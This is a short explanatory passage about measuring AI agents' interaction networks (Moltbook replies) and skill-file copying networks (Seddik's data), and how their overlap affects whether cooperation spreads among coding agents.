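These studies also measure interaction and copying in different places. The Moltbook networks show which agents reply to one another, while Seddik's network shows where skill files came from. The threshold depends on how much the interaction and copying networks overlap, so an operator would need to measure both for the same agents. If coding agents work with regular partners but take their skill files from popular strangers, having very few partners on average won't make cooperation spread.
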